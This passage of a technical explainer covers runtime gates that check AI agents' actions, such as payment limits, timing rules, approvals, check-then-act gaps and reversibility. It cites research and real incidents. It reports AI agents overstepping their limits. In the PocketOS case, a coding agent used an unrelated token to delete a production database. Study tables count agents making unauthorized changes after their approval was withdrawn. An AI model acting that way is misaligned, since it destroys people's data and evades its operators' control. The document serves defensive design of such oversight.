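Under the calendar-day limit, a faulty program could pay €50,000 just before midnight and another €50,000 just after it. If the limit exists to cap the damage before someone notices, the rolling limit is better. The calendar-day limit is easier for staff to predict and to reconcile with the day's accounts. A simple compromise is to keep one total per clock hour and add up the current hour and the 24 before it. This sometimes counts payments that are nearly 25 hours old, so it can block a payment that the rolling limit would allow, but it never lets the program exceed the rolling limit.

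The four-hour hold complicates both versions. If payments count only on release, the program can propose ten payments of €10,000 in one afternoon, and each will pass because none of the others has left yet. The service should therefore count a payment from the start of its hold and subtract it if someone cancels it.

MonPoly can count within a formula. Kekatos and colleagues use this to check that a device operates at most twice within six hours. When the device operates at hours 0, 2 and 5, MonPoly reports the third operation. Each operation in their log has its own number. Without these numbers, identical entries would merge into one, because the formula collects them in a set. Similarly, two payments of €10,000 to the same supplier could count as one if the log didn't include invoice numbers.

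### Which clock and which days

The gate should read the time from a clock that the agent can't set. If a proposal carried its own timestamp, the agent could skip the 72-hour wait by writing a later date. The time of the bank-details change needs the same protection.

Some systems set time limits by counting events instead of hours. Compound, a lending service that runs as programs on the Ethereum blockchain, timed the steps for changing its own code in blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions. A block count is hard to forge, but the time it covers varies with how fast blocks arrive. Tally's *Governance Analysis Period* (2021), the text of a proposal to change those steps, gives the existing voting period as 17,280 blocks, or 2.63 days. It would have been exactly three days at 15 seconds a block, but blocks were arriving faster. The proposal raised the number to 19,710 to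 restore three days.

Calendar rules also need a time zone. When it is 23:00 on Monday in Dublin, it is 01:00 on Tuesday in Athens, so a company with offices in both has to choose which city's midnight resets the daily limit. Days also vary in length. Sunday 25 October 2026 lasted 25 hours in both cities because the clocks went back. The simplest approach is to store the time of every event in universal time and convert to local time only for rules that mention days.

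Business days cause larger errors. A 2024 UK rule lets banks hold payments they suspect of fraud. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes the extra time as up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline, which is the end of the next business day. The law, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), sets the limit at the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. For an order received on a Monday, the extra time runs from the end of Tuesday to the end of Friday, which is 72 hours. For an order received on a Thursday, it runs from the end of Friday to the end of the following Wednesday, which is 120 hours. Coding the limit as "72 hours" would end that investigation two business days early.

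The payment program's 72-hour wait includes weekends, which can leave staff little time to notice fraud. If a fraudster replaces a supplier's account number at 17:00 on a Friday, the wait ends at 17:00 on Monday, after a single working day. A wait of three business days would give staff until Wednesday, but it would slow payments to honest suppliers and require the gate to have an accurate list of public holidays.

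### VIGIL

Some systems check only the order of events, not clock time. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for AI agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and tools from outside suppliers. A skill's documentation often contains rules in ordinary English. One such rule, from the data company Databricks, requires the agent to stop if its command-line tool is older than version 0.292.0. In a test run, the agent continued even though its version check had not confirmed a suitable version.

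VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into a uniform list of events. A language model translates the written rules into a small formal language, and a solver then checks whether the pending call would break any rule. The language has six basic forms. One prohibits an event, and another, "precedence", allows an event only after some other event has happened. The Databricks rule is a precedence rule because it allows each command only after a successful version check. A rule can also require both events to concern the same object, such as the same file.

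The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that judge one pending action at a time, and with a language model that read the whole run.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

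VIGIL's advantage is specific to these runs, in which violations often depended on an earlier step. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the attack, VIGIL performed about as well as the language model. It missed a script that created an archive and deleted the original file, because both steps happened inside the script and never appeared as separate events. It also raised a false alarm over one calendar change because the translation had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes.

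On another 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them as violations. They had replaced outside commands with harmless stand-ins, so the runs could not affect live systems. One finding was that an NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors. On the 152 test runs, the check took an average of 0.27 seconds out of a total of 4.38. Most of the rest went to translating the rules, which a company could do once and reuse.

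VIGIL can require a response within a given number of events, but not within a number of hours. "Notify the supplier within the next five events" could mean within a second or within a month. If a rule requires some later step, VIGIL checks the rule only at the end of the run. That works for an agent with a single task, but the payment program runs indefinitely, so its operators would have to choose a cut-off time, such as midnight.

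*Agent-C* is a similar system that applies timing rules while the language model is still writing its tool call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that Agent-C followed the rules in every test and caused no harm.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the program proposes a payment of €7,500 and the manager who should approve it is on holiday. If the gate just waits, the invoice becomes overdue without anyone having approved or rejected the payment. The frame should specify how long the gate waits and what happens when that time runs out.

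Refusing by default makes the supplier wait and may lose a discount. Proceeding by default may send money to a fraudster. Let $p$ be the chance that an unanswered payment is fraudulent, $L$ the loss if it is, and $d$ the cost of delaying a genuine one. Refusing is cheaper on average when

$$pL > (1-p)\,d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{d}{L+d}.$$

With $L$ at €7,500 and $d$ at €50, refusing is cheaper if more than about one in 150 unanswered payments is fraudulent. The fraud rate may be well above that for payments in general, since a fraudster can pick a moment when nobody is at work. Refusal is therefore the safer default for payments. With a stolen card, failing to freeze it is the more expensive mistake, so the gate should probably proceed with the freeze. In either case, the gate can try a second manager first. It should record a refusal for lack of an answer separately from a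 manager's "no", so that the program can propose the payment again.

Compound's procedure treats silence as rejection during a vote and as consent afterward. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to the code, and a proposal passes only with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favor, according to Compound's documentation. A successful proposal then waits two days in a "timelock", a program that delays its execution. After that, anyone can execute it unless someone has cancelled it. The documentation calls this pattern "time-delayed, opt-out". Normally only the proposer can cancel, although others can if the proposer loses too much voting support.

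Approval also expires. In *Compound V2 Proposal Execution and Timelock*, cursedid0l explains that the delay before execution can be set between 2 and 30 days, and that a change must be executed within 14 days after the delay ends. Without this deadline, someone could execute an old decision long after circumstances had changed.

### What waiting cost Compound

A change to Compound took at least a week, with two days for review, three for voting and two in the timelock. The proposal on Tally introduced the review period in April 2021 so that developers could look for errors before a vote.

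Compound's Proposal 62 passed with 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021 with an undetected error. The proposal changed how Compound distributed COMP to its users as rewards. The error let some users claim far more than they should have, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). By that evening they had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Robert Leshner, founder of the company behind Compound, put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the contract that paid the rewards.

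Nobody could stop the payments, because Compound's emergency brake, the "Pause Guardian", covered only four functions, such as borrowing and transfers, and not reward claims. Any repair had to wait the full week. Within hours a developer submitted Proposal 63 to suspend the rewards. On 3 October, while voters were considering it, someone triggered a routine transfer from Compound's reserve. Nobody had done this for about two months, so the transfer sent a backlog of 202,472.5 COMP to the faulty contract. Leshner now put the total at risk at about 490,000 COMP (The Cryptonomist, 2021).

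Voters backed Proposal 63, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that claimed rewards automatically. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those services and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the error. Compound Digest reported that by 14 October users had returned 163,000 COMP and about 200,000 were still missing. Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47*, written shortly before the fix, valued roughly 190,000 missing tokens at about $60 million.

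On these figures, users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP, slightly more than half of it after the first evening. A brake that covered reward claims could have kept much of that later share in place, but it could not have recovered the COMP already claimed.

The same two-day wait helped Compound stop a transfer in July 2024. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that an investor known as Humpy won a vote, with nearly 52% in favor, to move 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into a fund Humpy controlled. The vote ended on Sunday 28 July, and Bankless gave 30 July as the date of the transfer. In between, Compound's head of business development proposed paying 30% of the service's reserves to COMP holders who locked up their tokens, and threatened to remove Humpy's power over the contracts if the deal failed. Humpy cancelled the transfer, but the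 settlement was expensive.

These cases suggest using different delays for different changes. Raising the payment program's daily limit could take three days, while lowering it or stopping all payments should take effect at once. Tally Newsletter discusses a related option, a fast track with shorter delays but a higher voting threshold. Even an emergency stop has drawbacks, as the dispute over Proposal 63 showed.

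### The UK rule on suspicious payments

Compound imposed the same wait on every change, harmful or not. The UK rule, in force since 30 October 2024, lets a bank impose a delay only when it has a specific reason. The Treasury's memorandum cites losses of £459.7 million in 2023 from scams in which fraudsters persuaded people to send them money. It says banks need time to contact the customer and "break the spell".

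The regulation contains several timing rules:

- The bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the business day after it receives the order.
- By the same deadline, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful.
- It may hold the payment no longer than its enquiries require, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day.

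A program can check the deadlines if it has a calendar of business days, but comparing timestamps can't establish whether a suspicion was reasonable or a delay was necessary. The regulation also sets no default outcome if the customer never answers, so the bank still has to decide whether to execute the payment.

Banks have reasons both to use the power and to use it sparingly. Since 7 October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, as the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) explains, so a missed fraud costs them money. A delay can also cost them money, because they must cover any charges and interest it causes the customer to incur, even if the payment never goes through. This compensation excludes missed opportunities, so a customer whose genuine investment arrives four days late bears any lost gain. Before the delay rule took effect, HM Treasury forecast a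 net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, within a range of £38.5 million to £231 million.

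## How does a system check that an action is still feasible?

Permissions and timing rules can allow a payment that the account can't cover. A feasibility check therefore tests preconditions and resource limits. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the action, such as that the order matches the invoice. To test resource limits, the check compares what the action would use with what is available.

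In *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield distinguish consumable resources, such as money and time, from exclusive ones, such as a lock that only one user can hold. The operator $\otimes$ combines resources, and a stock $t$ is enough for an action that requires resources $c$ if some remainder $r$ satisfies $c \otimes r = t$. For money, this is subtraction. A stock of €12,000 covers a payment of €8,000 because €4,000 remains. Two claims on the same lock conflict, so their combination is undefined.

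Actions that are each feasible alone may not be feasible together. Suppose the payment program's account holds €12,000 and the bank allows overdrafts. The program proposes two payments of €8,000, a manager approves both, and each waits out its four-hour hold. The balance covers either payment but not both.

| Time | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Gate checks €8,000 for Alder: covered | €12,000 |
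| 10:05 | Gate checks €8,000 for Birch: covered | €12,000 |
| 14:00 | Program releases Alder's payment | €4,000 |
| 14:05 | Program releases Birch's payment | −€4,000 |

Both checks were correct when the gate ran them. But the two actions are jointly feasible only if their total cost fits within the balance, and the gate never calculated that total.

Actions can also interfere with each other without competing for a resource. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two AI agents on the same live cluster of servers. One agent listed the services running a faulty software version and repaired them. Meanwhile, the other created a test copy of one of those services, using the version it had read before the repair. Both reported success, but the new copy still ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up running the correct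 version.

### The gap between check and use

An action that was feasible when the system checked it may no longer be feasible when the system carries it out. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

AI agents lengthen the gap between checking a condition and acting on it because they spend seconds or minutes deciding what to do. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged that 56 contain a point where a change between calls could mislead the agent. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten agents that operate a web browser. In one test, the agents were instructed to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and all ten failed when the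 price on the page changed from $500 to $700 while they were thinking.

How often a verdict changes before it is used depends on the setting. *Approved Too Late* (2026) compares verdicts at the time of the check and at the time of use in five simulated systems. With the same delay in each system, the share of verdicts that had changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%.

### The atomic decision boundary theorem

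In *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (April 2026), Marcelo Fernandez proves that a system with such a gap can't guarantee that its actions are still allowed when they take effect. The proof uses the earlier model, in which $T$ gives the state that results from an action, and adds a predicate $\text{Adm}(s,a)$, which is true if action $a$ is admissible in state $s$. A system preserves admissibility if, in every possible trace, each of its own actions takes effect in a state where $\text{Adm}$ is true for that action.

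An atomic system computes the verdict and the new state in one indivisible step. A split system first records a verdict and later acts on it. Every split system then has a trace of this form:

$$s \xrightarrow{\text{decide}} s_D \xrightarrow{\text{outside event}} s^* \xrightarrow{\text{execute}} T(s^*, a)$$

1. In state $s$ the account holds €12,000. The gate allows a payment of €8,000 and records the verdict, which gives $s_D$.
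2. Another department withdraws €6,000. This outside event doesn't pass the gate, and in the new state $s^*$ the payment is no longer admissible.
3. The system acts on the recorded verdict and overdraws the account by €2,000.

In an atomic system, the payment comes either before the withdrawal, when the account still has the money, or after it, when the gate rejects or escalates the payment. The department could still overdraw the account by acting outside the gate, because the theorem covers only actions that the gate governs.

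The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The gate allows some action outright, and some outside event can make an action inadmissible. Fernandez states these as separate conditions, but the proof needs both to hold for the same action and starting state.
- The gate can't prevent, delay or reorder outside events.
- Outside events can occur between the decision and the execution.
- The gate sees only the current state and can't predict later ones.

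If nothing else can act between the feasibility check and the action, no outside event can make the action infeasible during that time. If outside events are possible but unlikely, an action that passes the check is only probably still feasible when the system carries it out, which may be good enough for small payments.

### Don't locks and transactions already solve this?

Databases have long had tools for this problem. A lock stops others from changing a record, and a transaction groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. Fernandez replies that these tools are ways to build the atomic step. A system that takes a lock before the decision and releases it after the execution is atomic, because no outside event can come between them. The reply is correct, but it means the theorem rules out little, since anything that closes the gap between decision and execution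 counts as atomic.

The theorem is still useful for spotting repairs that don't work. Checking again just before execution shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't close it. Jiang and colleagues added such a check to one browser agent and cut the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. They then ran 14 test cases ten times each and none went wrong, but a page could still change in that last fraction of a second. Another inadequate repair is to put the payment in a database transaction and leave the policy check outside it. The database then writes the payment completely or not at all, but the result of the policy check may be out of date.

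The result is, at its core, a more general form of the classical file problem. Fernandez lists three additions: the model covers the whole state instead of one file's permissions, it describes which systems are immune, and it includes escalation. Escalation seems the most valuable addition, because older analyses considered only "allow" and "deny".

The paper also sorts existing tools into the two classes. It counts Cedar and Open Policy Agent as split because another program carries out their decisions. It classes only the Agent Control Protocol as fully atomic, a system that Fernandez designed and describes in another paper of the same series. The protocol issues and consumes a single-use token in step with its own ledger. The paper calls Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, only "partially atomic" because its checks on one object can miss a change to a shared quota.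 By that standard, the Agent Control Protocol would also seem only partially atomic for a rule that depends on a balance held at an outside bank.

### An approval given at noon

Escalation lengthens the gap between checking an action and carrying it out. Suppose a manager approves an €8,000 payment at noon, the company puts the supplier under fraud review at two, and the program releases the money at three. The manager's decision was reasonable when it was made, but nobody has decided that the payment is still acceptable with the supplier under review.

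Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee only if the final decision and the execution form one atomic step. In the proof, the reviewer is a second gate, so the same three-step trace applies if the reviewer's "allow" and the payment are separate steps. In Fatmi's design, an approval therefore changes the state but doesn't release the action, and the gate then evaluates the action again under all the rules.

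The company has to specify which facts still matter at the second evaluation. In *After 'Allow'*, Muro gives the example of a supplier that changes its headquarters, chief executive and brand after an approval. None of these changes affects the payment, but a fraud flag switching from false to true does. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the gate can't reach the fraud service at the time of release. Holding the money is probably the right default for payments, as it is when a request for approval goes unanswered. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a system can compare an old approval with the current case only if it has kept the facts and rules behind the approval.

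A system that checks each fact separately can still allow a payment it should block. Suppose a manager approves a payment to a supplier's account. The account number then changes, and a second manager approves a payment to the new number but later withdraws the approval. If the system checks whether any approval is still valid, it finds the first one. If it then checks whether any approval names the current account, it finds the second. Both checks pass, although no valid approval covers a payment to the current account. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this evidence pooling and prevents it by requiring one approval to pass every test.

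Approvals have also failed in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the AI agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still applied after a change, such as someone rewriting a script that a user had approved running. In the other 12, the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as a command with hidden arguments.

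Telling the agent the rule is a weak substitute for a check that can block the action. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with a prompt that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. During each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorized change when nothing blocked it.

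| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The Fable figures leave out runs that the provider's safety filter blocked. In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change. But Sonnet and Fable often failed to check for it even when they had a tool to do so. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, provided it arrived before the agent acted.

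### Closing the gap and what it costs

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They scripted 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In most trials they forced a change into the gap, either a harmless one or one that made the action unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe writes (of all attempts) | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Median time |
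|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition inside the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

The separate check did no better than no check because the researchers always made the change after it. When changes came at random times, the check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, compared with 66% for unchecked writes in one busy configuration. A late check is therefore far better than none, though an attacker who can time the change might get more unsafe writes through than random changes would.

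A **version check** gives each record a number that goes up with every change, and allows a write only if the number is the same as when the agent read the record. This is simple, but any change blocks the write, so a clerk's note on a supplier's file would stop a payment just as a fraud flag would. The number must come from the system's own record of the read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the language model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number.

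A system can also re-check feasibility inside the transaction. The database tests the actual conditions as part of the write, so harmless changes don't block the action, but someone has to list every condition. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers missing from their lists, including an expired approval and an exhausted quota, and the check missed all five. The version check also missed the quota, because it was in a different table from the record being changed. Conditions that depend on data outside that record need a lock that everyone who changes the shared data also respects. In one test of this kind, the lock prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

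Simultaneous serializable transactions have the same effect as if they had run one after another. When two conflict, the database restarts one, which explains the longer time in the table.

**Reserving resources.** The payment service can set money aside when it accepts a proposal:

```
UPDATE account
SET available = available - 8000
WHERE id = 'main' AND available >= 8000;
```

The database runs the test and the subtraction as one step. Alder's payment reduces the available amount to €4,000 at 10:00, so Birch's payment fails at 10:05 instead of overdrawing the account four hours later. The drawback is that €8,000 stays unavailable during the hold, even if someone cancels the payment. Each reservation also needs an expiry time after the end of the hold, in case the program crashes. Reservations protect only against users who go through the same record. A direct debit would bypass it, so the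 company should also ask the bank to refuse transfers that the account can't cover.

A **single-use token** permits one exact action, once. This stops a program from paying an invoice twice because the first attempt seemed to time out. Wu and colleagues point out that a unique number on the token isn't enough, because the system must also record the token's use. They made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one token, repeated this 100 times, and exactly one attempt succeeded each time. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the system marks the approval as used before it sends anything irreversible. If it then crashes, the token can't be used again and the payment may or may not have been sent, so somebody has to check with the bank.

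Tokens can also carry an approval from one service to another. Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a token that expires after a time $\tau$, and the service making the change uses it up in the same step as the write. If the two services' clocks are each within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the token works for at most $\tau + 2\epsilon$. With a one-minute expiry and clocks accurate to a second, a manager who withdraws an approval may wait up to 62 seconds for the withdrawal to take effect. A shorter expiry reduces this delay but makes more tokens expire unused. The added checking took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds.

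These delays are tiny because the database holds its locks only during the write. Locks cause longer delays if an agent holds them while it decides what to do. In ten workloads where agents competed for the same data, Lyu and colleagues found that agents that held locks throughout ran only 1.04 times as fast as agents run one at a time, with 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Letting agents run without locks and restarting them after a conflict was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports that locking before each read removed stale reads in every setting tested, but its system silently dropped the conflicting operations. In the payment program, the agent should finish deciding before the payment service runs the short final check.

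### Planning several steps ahead

An action can pass every check and still leave a program unable to finish its work. Suppose a program pays invoices from an account holding €12,000. An invoice for €7,000 is due today, another for €8,000 is due in ten days, and a customer will pay in €5,000 next week. If the program pays the €8,000 invoice first, the remaining €4,000 can't cover the one due today. If it pays them in order of due date, the balance falls to €5,000, rises to €10,000 when the customer pays, and ends at €2,000 with both invoices paid.

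Chakraborty and colleagues study the general problem to decide whether a person blamed for an outcome could have prevented it. Given a set of actions with preconditions and costs, they ask whether some sequence of at most $k$ steps reaches a goal, with every step allowed and affordable when its turn comes. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. That means a computer can quickly check a proposed sequence, but no known method can always find one in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

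In the first half of the proof, a program checks a proposed sequence by going through it step by step, testing each precondition, subtracting each cost, and seeing whether the goal holds at the end. The second half shows that finding a sequence is hard by translating SAT, a famous hard problem, into this one. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In the translation, each step of the plan sets one variable, and the goal is to make the formula true.

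In this translation every action is free and every precondition holds, so the difficulty comes from combining the steps, and a larger budget wouldn't remove it. Thirty yes-or-no choices give more than a billion combinations, although good solvers avoid trying most of them.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are easy. If a program has one account, known income and a list of invoices it must pay, it only has to add up what is due by each date and compare the total with the money available by then. The problem is harder with several accounts. Two accounts with €9,000 each hold €18,000 in total, but they can't cover three payments of €6,000 unless the program may split a payment or move money between them. With many payments and accounts, this becomes bin packing, a standard NP-complete problem.

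This suggests separating the search from the check. A planner, which can be a solver or a language model, searches for a sequence of actions, and the gate only verifies it. If the planner finds nothing within its time limit, a feasible plan may still exist, so the program should report "no plan found" rather than "impossible".

The theorem also assumes that only the planned actions change the world. A customer may pay late, so the gate still has to check each step before it runs. A company can allow for this by planning with a lower balance than it expects. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that extra resources never make a feasible plan infeasible, as long as having more of a resource never causes a precondition to fail. Under that condition, a plan that works with €10,000 also works with €12,000.

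## How can rules single out actions that cannot be undone?

A mistaken payment costs little if the company can still cancel it, and perhaps the full amount if it can't. An action is reversible if a later step restores the earlier state, such as cancelling a payment during its hold. It is compensable if a later step only offsets the effect. A refund, for example, returns the money but leaves two entries in the accounts. It is irreversible if nobody can undo or offset it at an acceptable cost. What counts as acceptable is a matter of judgment. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) also defines irreversible decisions by the expected cost of reversing them, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political.

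The same action can fall into any of these classes.

| Action | Reversible while | Compensable while | Irreversible once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | The outbox still holds it | A correction can arrive before the reader acts | The reader has acted on it |
| Delete a file | The recycle bin still holds it | Last night's backup exists, so staff redo one day's work | No copy remains |
| Transfer money | The four-hour hold is running | An honest recipient will refund it | A fraudster has withdrawn it |

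Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the interface. Some email services wait 30 seconds before sending so that a user can cancel the message, but a program that sends by another route may not get that delay. It also depends on how much time has passed and who has relied on the result. An email quoting the wrong price does no harm until a customer orders at that price, and a correction sent after the order may not release the company from the sale.

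A list of dangerous action names is therefore a poor rule, because "delete" can mean a recycle bin in one place and permanent loss in another. It is better to test how long the service guarantees an undo. In Cedar, such a rule for deleting a storage volume could read:

```
@id("delete-with-undo")
permit (principal, action == Action::"deleteVolume", resource)
when { context.undoHours >= 48 };
```

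The service that carries out the deletion must supply the value of `undoHours`, because an agent could guess it. Since the rule is a permission rather than a prohibition, the gate blocks the deletion if `undoHours` is missing.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It stored its data with the hosting company Railway, whose dashboard and API handled the same deletion differently.

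Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about a day after the loss. According to Crane, on Friday 24 April an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions.

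The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database had been deleted. Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that the newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

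In Railway's account, written after the recovery, Abdelwahab confirms that the interface carried out the deletion immediately, with no undo, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse it (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Abdelwahab says Railway restored all the data. The backups had looked unavailable because the old interface deleted their records along with the volume, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post by Crane on 27 April confirming the recovery. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the request (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026).

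Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited authority. Crane says every Railway token had full authority and customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, and only a separate login method for outside apps offers finer permissions. PocketOS might not have been able to create a token for domains alone, but one limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion.

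PocketOS's rule against destructive actions was narrower than headlines suggested. As the agent quoted it afterward, the rule forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the wording didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, though a careful employee would have seen that the rule's purpose did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted, because the model writes them afterward.

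An executable rule with the same wording would not have stopped the deletion either, unless the gate denied actions by default. The gate would also have needed to control the token, because the agent called Railway's interface directly.

Railway then changed the interface so that volume deletions made through it can be reversed for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. The same request, with the same token, therefore went from irreversible to reversible without any change to the agent. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a hold from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon would have left time to reverse the deletion.

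The original deletion should still count as irreversible, because neither the agent nor PocketOS had any guarantee of recovery when the agent sent the request, and a rule must be based on what is known at that point. Other deletions have turned out better or worse. Chandler reports that an agent deleted the production database of the course provider DataTalks.Club and that Amazon's cloud business restored it within 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a deletion that erased months of work.

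### Delayed execution and staging

A delay turns an irreversible action into a reversible one for a fixed time. Before the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explained how the dashboard's delay works:

1. The service checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
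3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
4. After a cancellation, it restores the volume. Otherwise, it deletes the volume permanently.

If an error interrupts this process, the service clears the scheduled deletion time and reports the failure, so the delay fails closed at that point. An earlier step in the published code fails open. In simplified form, it reads:

```
if not delay_requested or user is missing or patch_id is missing:
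    delete_now(volume)
```

A patch is a set of changes that a user has submitted. If a bug drops the user's name or the patch number, the service deletes the volume immediately. A safer version would refuse the deletion when information is missing, and require a separate, explicit permission for immediate deletion. Neither Railway nor Crane connects this code to the PocketOS deletion, and Railway's spokesperson said that the agent had called an old route with no delay logic.

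A delay also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. An administrator might not read Railway's email before the delay ends, and an agent with access to the mailbox could delete it. The payment program should therefore send its notices to an account it can't reach. If the program can change the four-hour hold to zero, changing that setting is the irreversible step and needs the same protection as the payment.

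Staging means preparing an action in full but not carrying it out until it is released. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project, shows the user what would change, and applies nothing until the user deploys them. An email draft and a file of payments that an accountant sends to the bank each afternoon work the same way.

A delayed deletion goes ahead if nobody responds, while a staged one waits for approval. Staging is therefore better for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a production database. For hundreds of routine payments, staging would create a queue that staff approve without reading, so a delay seems more practical.

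### Compensating actions and sagas

Some tasks take many steps, and the system can't hold all of them back until the last one succeeds. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem dealt with this problem in databases in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a long task split into smaller transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which takes effect separately. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction $C_i$ for each step that may need one. If the task fails after step $j$, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

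$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

Suppose the payment program also places orders. It reserves €8,000 in the budget, orders a machine, and then tries to pay a deposit. If the deposit fails, the program works backwards, cancelling the order and then releasing the budget. If it released the budget first, another department could spend the money while the company still owed it to the supplier.

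Compensation doesn't return the world to its earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of an airline booking. To cancel it, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the number from before the booking would erase any reservations made since. Cancelling also doesn't reverse what other people did because of the booking, such as taking the train after seeing that the flight was full.

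A compensating action also has to be possible within the decision frame. Cancelling the machine order might require a €300 fee on a day when the program has used up its payment limit. The gate would then block the compensation and leave the company with an order it doesn't want. Before starting, the program should check that it has permission and money for each step and each compensation. A step with no compensation should come last wherever possible, after everything else that might fail has succeeded. For example, the program should check stock, delivery dates and the budget before it pays.

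### A second approver

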